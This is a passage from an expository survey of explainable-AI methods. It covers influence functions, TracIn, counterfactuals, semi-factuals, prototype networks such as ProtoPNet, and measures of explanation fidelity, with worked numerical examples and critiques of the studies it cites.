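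The last row of the table follows COLE, a later method by Kenny and Keane. It computes an attribution for every training example and looks for the example whose attribution is most similar to the input's. Kenny and Keane used attribution methods designed for neural networks, but the search works with any scores. Its results can be no better than the attributions it uses, and Poché and colleagues point out that researchers dispute whether attributions reflect a network's inner workings. They also find no agreement on which distance is best.

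Cunningham and Nugent (2009) observe in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* that users may not see why a case is relevant, even when it is well chosen. If a model matches two red, round objects by their shape, a person may assume that it matched them by colour. People can also misread the direction of an effect. If a refused applicant and the similar case both have a long credit history, a reader might think the long history contributed to the refusal, when it counted in the applicant's favour. Nugent and Cunningham's short texts are meant to prevent this, but they work by adding a feature attribution to the case.

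### Influence on training

A different way to connect a case with a prediction is to ask how the prediction would change if the case had not been in the training data. Retraining the model without each example in turn would answer this, but it is usually far too slow. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the answer with a technique that statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s. The influence of a training example z on the prediction for an input t is

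I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

- L is the loss, which measures how far a prediction is from the label.
- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, the rate at which it changes as each of the model's parameters changes. It tends to be large when the model fits z badly, so outliers can be very influential.
- H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how strongly the training data as a whole resist a change in the parameters. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, makes z more influential if it pulls the parameters in a direction that the other examples hardly resist.
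- ∇L(t) converts the resulting change in the parameters into a change in the loss on t.

The formula gives the rate at which the loss on t changes as training gives more weight to z. Removing one of n examples takes away a weight of 1/n, so the loss should change by about −I(z, t)/n. If the loss rises, z was helping the prediction.

To explain a single prediction, we can compute influence with the model's predicted label instead of the true one. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) does this for text and reverses the sign of the influence score, so a positive score means that removing the training example would make the model less confident in its prediction. It also rescales the scores to have the same average and spread for every input. The rescaled scores show which examples mattered most for an input, but they don't measure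 how much those examples mattered.

Similar cases are not always influential. Suppose we fit a linear model by least squares, using the four rows as training data. The best fit is x1/2 + x2, which gives 3/2 at (1,1). Leaving out any one of the other three rows and refitting changes this prediction to 1. The row (0,0), which differs from (1,1) in both features, is therefore as influential as the two nearest rows.

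Koh and Liang found the same in real models. They trained two classifiers to tell dogs from fish, using 900 photographs of each, and explained why both correctly recognised the same fish. One was a support vector machine that compared pixels, and training photographs with very different pixels from the fish's had almost no influence on its prediction. The other was a neural network. Distance in pixels mattered much less for its prediction, and some of the most helpful training photographs were of dogs. A person shown a dog as the explanation for a fish would need to know a lot about the training to understand it.

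Influence is easier to use for finding faults in the data. Koh and Liang trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, of whom three had returned. They planted a fault by removing 20 of the children who hadn't, so that three of the remaining four had. The model then misclassified many children in the test data. For one such child, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient in the training data. The fault was harder to see from the model's coefficients, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one that marked a patient as a child. Koh and Liang already knew what the four influential patients had in common. Someone who didn't would have had to notice it, although a version of the formula that measures the influence of each feature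 of a training example did point to age.

Computing influence requires the training data and the model's gradients. A developer has both, but a refused applicant has neither.

### TracIn and representer points

TracIn, which researchers at Google introduced in 2020, follows the course of training instead of analysing the finished model. Each time training adjusts the parameters to fit an example z, the loss on t changes slightly. TracIn estimates the total of these changes from copies of the model saved along the way:

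TracIn(z, t) = Σ ηₖ ∇L(t, θₖ) · ∇L(z, θₖ),

where θₖ is the k-th saved set of parameters and ηₖ is the learning rate, or step size, at that point. A positive total means that training on z reduced the loss on t. There is no Hessian to invert, and training doesn't have to have reached a minimum. But the total doesn't estimate what would happen without z, because other examples might have taught the model the same thing.

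The missing Hessian can make harmful training examples appear helpful. Koh and Liang left H⁻¹ out of their formula for a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. Every 7 in the training data then appeared to help the model recognise a 7, and every 1 appeared to hurt. In fact, many of the harmful images were 7s that were unusual for the model. TracIn would give the same wrong result for this model, because pixel values are never negative, so every term in its sum has the same sign for a given pair of images.

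Representer points, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University introduced in 2018, split a network's score for a class into one term for each training example:

f(t) = Σ αᵢ h(xᵢ) · h(t).

Here h is again the list of activations in the last hidden layer, so h(xᵢ) · h(t) measures how similar the two inputs are in that layer. The number αᵢ reflects how strongly a training example influences training, and is larger in magnitude for examples that the model still fits badly. An example therefore needs both similarity to t and a large αᵢ to get a large term. The terms add up to the score, much as Shapley scores add up to a prediction, but the calculation holds everything below the last layer fixed. The sum is also exact only if training has reached a minimum with a penalty on the size of the last layer's weights.

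### How well influence predicts retraining

The influence formula can be checked by removing an example and retraining the model. The formula assumes that the training loss is smooth and has a single minimum, which the model has reached. Koh and Liang tested it on logistic regression, which meets these conditions, using 55,000 handwritten digits. For the 500 most influential examples, the estimates closely matched the actual changes in loss.

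Neural networks don't meet the conditions. Koh and Liang also tested one with 2,616 parameters that had not finished training, and for the 100 most influential examples the estimated and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86. This is encouraging, but after each removal they continued training from the existing parameters instead of starting afresh, which favours the formula by keeping the new model close to the old one. The network was also so small that the result is only weak evidence about language models with billions of parameters, for which the same test would need a long training run for every example removed.

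The formula also assumes that the removal is a small change. In the linear model fitted to the four rows, it estimates that leaving out (1,0), a quarter of the data, lowers the prediction at (1,1) by 1/8, when the true change is 1/2. Removing one applicant among thousands is a much smaller change, but the problem returns when we remove a whole group, such as all the applicants from one branch. Suppose a model predicts the average outcome in its training data, and we remove half the data, all with the same outcome. The prediction then moves twice as far as the formula's estimate.

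Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, add a correction to influence functions for groups of training examples. For linear models, the corrected estimates correlated better with the true effects across groups of different sizes and types.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual for an input x is the closest x′ that gets a different output, or a particular output that someone wants. The usual way to generate one, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed, is to search for the x′ that minimises

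λ(f(x′) − y′)² + Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| / MADⱼ,

where y′ is the desired output and λ sets how much reaching it matters compared with staying close to x. MADⱼ is the median absolute deviation of feature j, a measure of how much the feature usually varies. Dividing by it puts income in euros and age in years on a common scale.

In the four-row example, the counterfactual for (1,1) depends on whether the person wants a higher or lower output. For a higher output, it is (0,1), which changes x1 and raises the output to 3/2. For a lower output, it is (0,0), the only row with a lower one, which changes both features. Neither counterfactual shows how much x2 contributed to the original output. A counterfactual shows one change that would work, and the reader has to find out whether other changes would work and whether this one is possible in real life.

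### Retrieved and generated counterfactuals

We can look for counterfactuals among real cases or generate new ones. Both have drawbacks. In the copied-feature example, the model outputs x1, and x2 always equals x1 in the data. For the input (1,1), the only real case with a different output is (0,0). It is realistic, but it also changes x2, which the model doesn't use. The generated counterfactual (0,1) changes only x1, but no such case occurs in the data.

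*Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (Keane and Smyth, 2020) examines how often real cases make good counterfactuals, meaning ones that differ from the input in at most two features. In its example, an 80 kg man who drank six units in an hour on an empty stomach is over the limit for driving. A good counterfactual is the same man drinking the six units over an hour and a half, which puts him under the limit. A bad one is a woman who had a full meal and drank 6.5 units over three hours. She is also under the limit, but the man can't tell which of the four differences matters.

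Keane and Smyth compared pairs of cases on opposite sides of a class boundary in 20 standard datasets. In nearly all the datasets, fewer than 1% of the pairs differed in two features or fewer. This figure understates how many inputs have a good counterfactual, because an input needs only one among thousands of pairs, and because the count treated two incomes as different even if they were a cent apart. When the researchers allowed differences of about 1% to 2% in five datasets, about 11% of cases had a good counterfactual.

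They therefore combined the two approaches. Their method works as follows:

1. Find all the pairs of real cases that have different classes but differ in at most two features.
2. For a new input, find the pair with the member most like it.
3. Copy the input, but replace the features that differ within the pair with the values from the other member.
4. Ask the model for the class of the result. If it hasn't changed, try the values of other real cases from the desired class.

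This raised the share of inputs with a good counterfactual from 11% to just over 40% without the search in step 4, and to nearly 94% with it. On a wine dataset with 6,400 cases, the share rose from 6% to almost 90%. The new counterfactuals were on average 10% to 20% further from the input than the real ones. Taking the closer result when both versions found one removed this gap.

Keane and Smyth expect these counterfactuals to be more plausible because every value comes from a real case. But the values come from two different cases, so the combination may be unrealistic, as can also happen when marginal Shapley scores mix values from different applicants. In the copied-feature example, the only pair with different outputs is (1,1) and (0,0), so the method returns (0,0), the same case that simple retrieval finds. The limit of two features is also an assumption, based on experiments about how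 people learn categories rather than on tests of explanations.

### How hard it is to find the best one

Finding the closest counterfactual can take an enormous amount of computation. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects proofs of how hard the problem is for different models. Fast algorithms exist for linear classifiers, single decision trees and models whose output never falls when a feature rises. The problem is NP-hard for neural networks and ensembles of trees, so an algorithm that solved every case quickly would also make it possible to solve many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

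Artelt and colleagues prove that even finding a nearly optimal counterfactual is hard. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a counterfactual whose value of Wachter's objective is within a fixed factor of the best, or even within a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the model. This holds for neural networks with a single hidden layer, averages of decision trees and nearest-neighbour models, if the features are yes/no.

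With d yes/no features, a counterfactual changes at least one and at most d of them, so any input with the desired output is at most d times as far from the original as the closest such input. The main difficulty must therefore be finding any input whose output is near the desired one.

These results concern the worst case. An applicant described by ten yes/no features has only 1,023 alternatives, and a computer can try them all. Artelt and colleagues note that practical search methods often find useful counterfactuals, though without any guarantee, and that the problem is still largely open for features with continuous values, such as income. They suggest accepting a counterfactual with reasonable properties instead of demanding the best one. That seems fine for most applicants, though a lender could then report a change that is harder to make than necessary without anyone noticing.

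An applicant might spend a year paying down card balances, but following this advice may no longer work if the lender has since retrained the model. A robust counterfactual works for every plausible variation of the model. Finding the closest one is also NP-hard for neural networks.

### Semi-factuals

A semi-factual shows that the output would have been the same even if part of the input had been different. If a lender refuses a loan of $70,000, a semi-factual might be "even if you had asked for $10,000, we would have refused". The applicant learns that the amount isn't the main obstacle, but doesn't learn what the main obstacle is.

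Poché and colleagues define a semi-factual as the case furthest from the input among those that get the same output. Many methods instead change one feature as far as possible and keep the others close to their original values. Artelt and colleagues also describe a definition in which the explanation is the smallest sufficient set, meaning the fewest features that guarantee the output "even if" all the others change. For neural networks, finding this set is believed to be even harder than finding the closest counterfactual.

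In the four-row example, the semi-factual for (1,1) is (1,0), because the output would still be 1 if x2 were 0. This row also served earlier as a similar case, which suggested that the prediction is normal for such inputs. As a semi-factual, it suggests that x2 doesn't matter. Since x2 is a yes/no feature, there are no other values to check. If the feature were a loan amount, a reader would probably assume that every amount between those in the two cases gets the same output, which may not be true of a complicated model.

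Semi-factuals also call for caution because they can be persuasive. Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, cite psychological research in which "even if" thoughts weakened people's belief that one thing had caused another, reduced regret and helped to talk people out of acting. These effects may benefit a farmer who could grow the same crop with half as much fertiliser, but a lender could also use them to discourage an applicant from challenging a refusal.

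### Adding a reason

Aryal and Keane's method, ISF, adds the missing reason to a semi-factual. In their example, Mark has a credit score of 550 and has been approved for a $20,000 loan. A plain semi-factual tells him that he would be approved even if he asked for $65,000. An informative one adds that this is because his credit score is good enough. The method has four steps:

1. Search for realistic inputs with the same output that differ greatly in one feature, here the loan amount, and as little as possible in the others.
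2. Move from the original input to each of these in a straight line, and calculate every feature's contribution at ten points along the way.
3. Choose the input for which the contribution of the changed feature falls most steadily.
4. Give as the reason the feature whose contribution rises most steadily.

The idea is that as the loan amount supports approval less, approval must depend more on the credit score. On four of the five datasets tested, nearly all of the method's semi-factuals showed this pattern. The method selects semi-factuals for this pattern, so the result doesn't show that the named feature is really the reason for the prediction.

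The four-row example raises a doubt about how the method measures contributions. Moving from (1,1) to (1,0), the Shapley score of x2 falls from 1/4 to −1/4 and that of x1 rises from 0 to 1/2, which is the expected pattern. But Aryal and Keane use only main effects, the part of a Shapley score left after removing interactions between pairs of features. With two features, the main effect of x1 depends only on x1's own value, so it is 1/4 in both rows and the method would detect no rise. In a model with more features, a rise can come from interactions among three or more of them, or from small changes in the other features during the search, but neither is quite the explanation that Mark receives.

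Aryal and Keane then tested whether people prefer the added reason. They recruited 15 native English speakers online and showed each of them 32 loan decisions, half approvals and half refusals. Each decision came with a plain semi-factual and an informative one, and participants chose the one they thought would be more useful feedback for the customer. In a second study, 15 other people chose between two plain semi-factuals, one the method rated good and one it rated bad.

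| Preferred explanation | Approved loans | Refused loans |
|---|---|---|
| With a reason, over one without | 69% | 80% |
| Rated good by the method, over one rated bad | 69% | 81% |

Aryal and Keane report that the preference for a reason was statistically significant (p < 0.0001). With 15 people, a share of 69% can reach that level only if the test treats each choice as coming from a different person. Choices by the same person tend to be alike, so the evidence is weaker than it appears, but the preference is large enough that it may well be real.

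It is less clear what the preference means. In the second study, the explanations rated good also changed the loan amount or other feature by more, and a customer learns more from hearing that $65,000 would be approved than from hearing the same about $30,000. The size of the change is a simpler explanation for the ratings than Aryal and Keane's suggestion that participants may have sensed the hidden reason. In the first study, only one of the two explanations contained a reason, so people might have liked any plausible reason, even a false one. Comparing true and false reasons would have tested this. Neither study asked participants to predict a decision or advise a customer, so both measured only how useful the explanations seemed.

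## Prototypes and models that classify by comparison

A prototype is a typical case, or part of one, that stands for a group or class. A method chooses its prototypes once, from the whole dataset, and uses the same ones to explain every input, whereas a nearest neighbour depends on the input. Suppose we group the rows in the four-row example by output. The rows (1,0) and (1,1) both have an output of 1, so either can be the prototype of that group. The row (0,1) is a nearest neighbour of (1,1), but it can't be the prototype of that group because it belongs to a different one.

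A prototype alone doesn't show which of its features make it typical. Someone who sees only the prototype (1,0) can't tell that x1 matters to the group and x2 doesn't.

### The Bayesian Case Model

*The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) describes each group by a prototype, which is a real case from the data, and a subspace, which is the set of features that matter for the group. The two rows with an output of 1 have the same value of x1 but different values of x2, so their subspace is x1.

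In the Bayesian Case Model (BCM), each feature of a case comes from one of the groups. If the feature is in that group's subspace, it usually has the prototype's value. Otherwise, all values are equally likely on average. Each possible value has a weight λ, which rises to λ(1 + c) for the prototype's value if the feature is in the subspace. For example, if a feature in the subspace has three possible values, λ is 1 and c is 50, the prototype's value has a weight of 51 and the other two have a weight of 1 each. The average probability of the prototype's value is then 96%. An algorithm searches for the groups, prototypes and subspaces that best fit the data. In a collection of recipes, one group had "Generic Chili Recipe" as its prototype and beer, chili powder and tomato as its subspace.

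Kim and colleagues tested the prototypes on 24 people. Each person saw only the ingredients of 16 recipes and assigned each recipe to one of four to six groups. For eight recipes, each group was described by the ingredients of its prototype. For the other eight, it was described by an equally long list of its top ingredients according to latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a standard method that describes a group by how likely each ingredient is. People chose the right group 85.9% of the time with prototypes and 71.3% with LDA's lists. They took about 32 seconds per recipe with either, and their ratings of the two didn't differ significantly, so they may not have noticed that prototypes helped them more.

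The reported significance test treats all 384 answers as independent, although each person gave 16 of them, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it appears. The difference is still large, and it shows that a real recipe can convey a group better than a list of common ingredients. The experiment didn't test the subspaces, because participants didn't see them. It also measured how well people understood groups in the data, and nobody had to predict a black box's output.

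### Criticisms

Prototypes leave out unusual cases. MMD-critic, which Kim, Khanna and Koyejo introduced in 2016, adds criticisms, which are cases that the prototypes represent badly. It first chooses prototypes, one at a time, to minimise the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how much the prototypes as a group differ from the data. It then calculates for each case x

w(x) = average similarity of x to the data − average similarity of x to the prototypes.

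The criticisms are cases for which w(x) is far from zero, and the method favours ones that differ from each other.

In a made-up example, six of ten borrowers are employees, three are self-employed and one is a pensioner. The similarity between two people is 1 if they are of the same kind and 0 otherwise. The best three prototypes are two employees and one self-employed person. Then w is 1/10 − 0 = 0.1 for the pensioner, 6/10 − 2/3 ≈ −0.07 for an employee and 3/10 − 1/3 ≈ −0.03 for a self-employed person, so the pensioner is the first criticism. A loan officer who sees this criticism knows that the prototypes don't cover everyone.

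If the similarity measure uses only the borrowers' features, the prototypes and criticisms, like nearest neighbours, describe the data more than the model.

### ProtoPNet

A prototype network avoids this problem by using the prototypes to make its predictions. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known one, ProtoPNet, which classifies images. Its prototypes are parts of images, such as a bird's head or wing. It works as follows:

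1. An ordinary image network converts the image into a 7 × 7 grid. Each position holds a list of numbers that roughly describes one patch of the image.
2. Each prototype is a list of the same length, and each class has ten prototypes. For each prototype, the network calculates the squared distance d² to all 49 positions and keeps the smallest.
3. It converts this distance into a similarity, log[(d² + 1)/(d² + ε)], where ε is a tiny constant. The closer the patch is to the prototype, the higher the similarity.
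4. It multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up to get a score for each class. It then converts the scores into probabilities.

The next table shows the calculation for an image of a bird, with made-up distances and only two classes of two prototypes each. It uses natural logarithms and sets ε to 0.0001. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other.

| Prototype | Smallest d² | Similarity | Points for sparrow | Points for finch |
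|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow's head | 0.1 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 0 |
| Sparrow's wing | 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Finch's head | 0.25 | 1.61 | 0 | 1.61 |
| Finch's wing | 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Score | | | 3.50 | 2.30 |

The network predicts a sparrow, with a probability of e^3.50/(e^3.50 + e^2.30), or about 77%.

Training has three stages. The first adjusts the image network and the prototypes so that every training image has a patch close to a prototype of its own class, and its patches are far from the prototypes of other classes. The second, called projection, replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a training image of its class. Each prototype then corresponds to part of a real photograph, which the explanation can show. The third adjusts the weights between prototypes and classes, pushing the weights between a prototype and other classes towards zero. Chen, Li and colleagues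 prove that if projection moves the prototypes only slightly, it can't change a correct prediction that was confident enough.

The explanation for a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker showed the bird's head beside a prototype of the species' head (similarity 6.499) and its wing beside a prototype wing (similarity 4.392).

### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who worked on both BCM and ProtoPNet, argues that high-stakes decisions should rely on models like these instead of black boxes with explanations added afterwards. She argues that an added explanation can't match the black box everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the black box. If it agrees with the black box for 90% of applicants, it is wrong for the other 10%, and an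 applicant can't tell which group they are in. Black boxes also make mistakes hard to see. COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending, depends on many inputs, and a typing error in one of them can go unnoticed.

People accept these drawbacks because they expect black boxes to be more accurate. Rudin considers this expectation largely a myth when the features are meaningful. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs equally well.

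The argument about accuracy is strong for tabular data such as the home-equity loans, where the readable model did slightly better than the black boxes. The argument that added explanations must be partly wrong is less convincing for explanations of single predictions. In the four-row example, "the output is 1 because x1 is 1" is completely true at (1,1), although it can't replace the whole table. But it is hard to guarantee that an explanation of a large model's prediction is completely true, so the objection applies to most of the explanations people use.

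Chen, Li and colleagues used ProtoPNet to test whether the argument extends to images. They compared it with ordinary networks across six network designs, using photographs of 200 bird species cropped to show mainly the bird. ProtoPNet was 1.5 and 2.9 percentage points more accurate with two of the designs and 0.3 to 3.5 points less accurate with the other four. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets gave 84.8% accuracy, close to the best networks of the time, but a reader then has three times as many prototypes to examine.

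### What the network counts as similar

A prototype explanation is faithful by construction if the model calculates its output only from the similarities and the explanation reports all of them with their weights. The table for the sparrow meets this condition. The guarantee doesn't cover the image network that produces the grid. That network is still a black box, so the explanation correctly shows that two patches are close in the network's internal space, but not why they are close.

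In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) point out that people can understand such an explanation only if they and the network find the same patches similar. They tested whether ProtoPNets trained on the bird photographs find patches similar when people do, and vice versa.

In the first test, they searched for tiny changes to an image that would make the network match a prototype to the wrong place. No pixel changed by more than 8 of its 255 brightness levels. In one example, the network matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity score than the real head had received, but still named the right species. They tried to move the matches of the five most similar prototypes in each of 200 correctly classified images. At least one match moved in 99.5% of the images with one network and 93.0% with another.

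Somebody has to design such noise deliberately, but the second test is more worrying because it involves an ordinary fault in the data. Hoffmann and colleagues saved the training images of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEGs, which people can barely distinguish from the originals. The networks were about 80% to 82% accurate on test images compressed in the same way, but only 45% to 50% accurate on the original test images. They had learned to use the traces of compression, yet the explanations showed only patches of birds. Something similar could happen if a hospital took most of its scans of one disease on the same machine.

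Prototypes can reveal that a network has learned a shortcut, if the shortcut is something people can see. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on prototype networks, describes a network that classified skin lesions and learned coloured patches as a prototype. These patches appeared only in images of benign lesions, so a doctor who saw the prototype could recognise the fault.

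Hoffmann and colleagues also tried to repair both problems. Training on images with deliberately harmful noise reduced the success rate of their first test to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 56.3% for one network and from 79.6% to 58.8% for the other. They could reduce the compression problem with less loss of accuracy. When they compressed a random half of the training images, whatever the species, accuracy on the original test images was 76% to 78%, and the similarities changed much less when they removed the compression.

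High accuracy doesn't show that a model's prototypes are meaningful. *Birds look like cars* (2025) describes a manipulated network that identified bird species with 85% accuracy by comparing the birds with prototypes of cars.

### Whether the marked patch is the one that matters

ProtoPNet marks the matching patch by enlarging its 7 × 7 grid of similarities to the size of the image and drawing a rectangle around the highest values. But the similarity at each position in the grid can depend on a much larger area of the image, including parts outside the rectangle.

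Elhadri and colleagues describe a test for this that alters the background and measures whether the similarity to the prototype changes. One repair trains the network to mark the same place when the rest of the image is hidden. Another, ProtoPFaith, uses Shapley values to find the pixels that affect the similarity. The resulting map is better founded, but this method adds an explanation to a model designed not to need one, and it raises questions about what it means for a pixel to be absent.

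A prototype should also mark the same part of the object in different images. If it marks a beak in one photograph and a foot in the next, a person can't give it a stable meaning. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, measure this consistency by recording which labelled parts of a bird fall inside the marked area across all test images. Elhadri and colleagues also report that different training runs often produce different prototypes.

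### How many prototypes a prediction needs

A full explanation of ProtoPNet's prediction of a bird's species would list 2,000 similarities, ten for each of the 200 species. ProtoPNet shows only the highest few, which may not be enough to determine the prediction. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of a sufficient set to prototypes. Its method adds prototypes to the explanation, starting with the most similar, until the listed similarities guarantee the prediction.

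In the sparrow example, suppose the explanation shows only the sparrow's head, with a similarity of 2.40. A reader knows the other similarities are no higher, but both finch prototypes could still reach 2.40, which would give the finch 4.80 points. Adding the finch's head, at 1.61, limits the finch to 3.22 points, but the sparrow is guaranteed only 2.40. Adding the sparrow's wing, at 1.10, raises the sparrow to 3.50 and limits the finch to 1.61 + 1.10 = 2.71. The explanation therefore needs three of the four prototypes to guarantee that the sparrow scores higher.

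Guaranteeing a prediction required an average of 239 prototypes for bird photographs and 25 for car models. Only handwritten digits required fewer than ten. Wrong predictions required more prototypes than correct ones, with an average of 352 compared to 217 for birds. These numbers may overstate what is necessary, because the method allows for any combination of similarities within the limits, including combinations that no real image would produce. Still, a reader who sees ten prototypes can't rule out that a different bird would have matched them equally well and been classified differently.

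Newer networks need fewer. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond $L_2$*, trained five prototype networks on the same birds and repeated the calculation:

| Network | Accuracy | Average number of prototypes for a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 |
| ProtoPNet with Gaussian prototypes | 81.4% | 95 |

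ProtoPool lets several classes share a prototype. PIP-Net does too, and it is trained to assign the same prototype to matching patches in two altered copies of an image. None of its weights are negative, and most are zero, so fewer prototypes can affect each class. TesNet compares patches by the angle between their vectors instead of the distance. Results varied widely between images. For PIP-Net, the standard deviation was 38, about twice the average.

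### Accuracy of newer networks

The comparison by Soria, Grastien and colleagues doesn't include an ordinary network, so it doesn't show how much using prototypes reduces accuracy. Elhadri and colleagues still list lower accuracy among the main obstacles to using prototype networks, along with slow and unstable training.

The ranking of prototype networks also depends on how researchers train them. Schlinge and colleagues gave three of them the same underlying image network and found that PIP-Net was the most accurate on all four of their datasets. Its accuracy on birds was 74.0%, compared with 70.2% for ProtoPNet and 67.3% for ProtoPool. They say their training wasn't ideal for any of the three, which may explain why the accuracies are lower than in the table. For each bird, an average of 1,348 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes had similarity scores above a tenth of the highest score, compared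 with 68 of PIP-Net's 858.

They also removed ProtoPNet's apparent background prototypes, and its accuracy on birds fell from 70.2% to 69.1%. They take this as a sign that the background still mattered to the predictions. But the fall is smaller than the variation between their training runs, so it is weak evidence.

### Whether people see the match

Few studies have experts judge whether the matches make sense. One exception, *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning*, used ProtoPNet to classify breast lesions as benign or malignant. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two classes, was 70%, compared with 64% for an ordinary network. Two radiologists rated 22 matches between lesions and prototypes on a scale from 1 to 5. One rated 14 of the matches 3 or higher, the other 10, and the average rating was 2.85. They found the benign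 prototypes more relevant (3.4) than the malignant ones (1.9). One of them suggested that the computer might be using different shades of grey from those radiologists learn to read. With two raters and a small dataset, the study isn't conclusive, but the result fits Hoffmann and colleagues' warning that the mismatch would be harder to notice in medical images than in photographs of birds.

*Engram Memory Network* (2026) uses two automatic measures designed to approximate human judgements of visual similarity, because asking people wasn't feasible. By these measures, its prototypes matched the inputs about 17% better on average than those of the best earlier method. This is only indirect evidence that people would see the match, and it doesn't show which aspect of the patch the network used.

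Elhadri and colleagues describe two fixes that address that question more directly. ProtoConcepts shows several patches for each prototype, so a person can look for what the patches have in common. LucidPPN separates colour from shape and texture, so a birdwatcher could see whether a match depends on a red head or a long beak. Neither method fully describes a prototype, and the person still has to work out which shape or texture the network responded to.

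Prototypes can also explain a network that wasn't built to use them. *EPIC* (2025) finds prototypes for a trained network by applying a reversible transformation to its final layer, which leaves the predictions unchanged. In a user study, people saw explanations for the two highest-scoring classes and identified the network's choice more often than chance. *ProDG* (2026), which also adds prototypes after training, asked people to choose between an explanation based on the highest-scoring classes and one based on random classes. Participants did better than chance on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. This test is easier than *EPIC*'s, because someone who sees a dog can reject prototypes of a lorry without knowing how the network recognised the dog.

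## Fidelity: whether an explanation is true of the model

People use the word "fidelity" for at least four properties of an explanation:

- The features it shows are enough to reproduce the model's output.
- Removing those features changes the output.
- It matches an answer that researchers already know to be right.
- It allows someone to work out how the model behaves on other inputs.

An explanation can have one of these properties without the others. In Štrumbelj and Kononenko's example, either of two features is enough for an output of 1, so giving the model only one of them reproduces the output, but removing that one and keeping the other doesn't change it.

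### Insertion and deletion curves

*RISE* (2018), which introduced a method for explaining image classifiers, proposed two measures of fidelity that need only queries to the model. Deletion removes an image's pixels, most important first, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. If the explanation is good, the probability falls quickly and the area under its curve is small. Insertion adds the pixels to an empty image in the same order, so a good explanation gives a large area.

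The two measures can favour different explanations. Suppose a credit model predicts a 95% risk of default for an applicant because of late payments, large debts and a low income. We remove a feature by replacing its value with that of a typical applicant.

| Features kept | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Late payments | 60% |
| Debts | 20% |
| Income | 20% |
| Late payments and debts | 65% |
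| Late payments and income | 60% |
| Debts and income | 90% |
| All three | 95% |

The Shapley scores are 32.5 points for late payments, 27.5 for debts and 25 for income. The next table compares this ranking with one that puts debts first.

| Ranking | Risk as we insert features | Area | Risk as we delete features | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, debts, income | 10, 60, 65, 95% | 0.59 | 95, 90, 20, 10% | 0.54 |
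| Debts, late payments, income | 10, 20, 65, 95% | 0.46 | 95, 60, 20, 10% | 0.44 |

The Shapley ranking does better on insertion because late payments raise the risk most by themselves. The other ranking does better on deletion because removing the debts lowers the risk to 60%, while removing the late payments leaves it at 90%.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) finds a similar conflict for images. Maps concentrated on a small area tend to do well on deletion, while maps spread over a larger area do well on insertion. The paper recommends deletion because the first altered images are still close to the original, whereas insertion starts from a black image. This reason is sensible, but deletion is also the measure on which the paper's own method does best.

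*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that such conflicts can occur between three common measures. Two of them are single steps of the curves above. Sufficiency is the fall in probability when the model receives only the selected features, so a smaller fall is better. Comprehensiveness is the fall when it receives everything else, so a larger fall is better. In the credit example, late payments score better on sufficiency (a fall of 35 points, against 75 for debts), and debts score better on comprehensiveness (35 points, against 5 for late payments).

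Shanklin and colleagues think the right measure depends on what an explanation is meant to show. A list of features could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, and we can't check the list until we know which. In their example, American credit law, a lender that refuses an applicant must give the main reasons, and these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered". The official guidance allows the lender to find these reasons by comparing the applicant either with people who scored at or just above the pass mark or with all applicants. The two comparisons could produce different lists, each accurate for its own comparison. This is a good argument for deciding what an explanation is meant to show before choosing a measure, since otherwise developers can pick whichever measure favours their method.

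### Removing features and retraining

Deletion soon produces images unlike anything the model saw in training. The probability may fall because the model lost important information or simply because the image looks strange. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain") to separate these causes:

1. Rank the pixels in every training and test image by importance.
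2. Replace a share of the highest-ranked pixels with a fixed value.
3. Train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with larger shares, training five networks each time to reduce the effect of chance.

The new network was trained on images with blanks, so its accuracy should fall only if the missing pixels held information that the rest of the image lacks. In a test on artificial data, accuracy stayed level until ROAR had removed 75% of the features and began removing the informative ones.

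However, ROAR tests a different network from the one we want to explain, and it can reject a correct explanation when features duplicate each other. In the copied-feature example, if we remove the only feature the model uses and retrain, the new model can use the copy and lose no accuracy.

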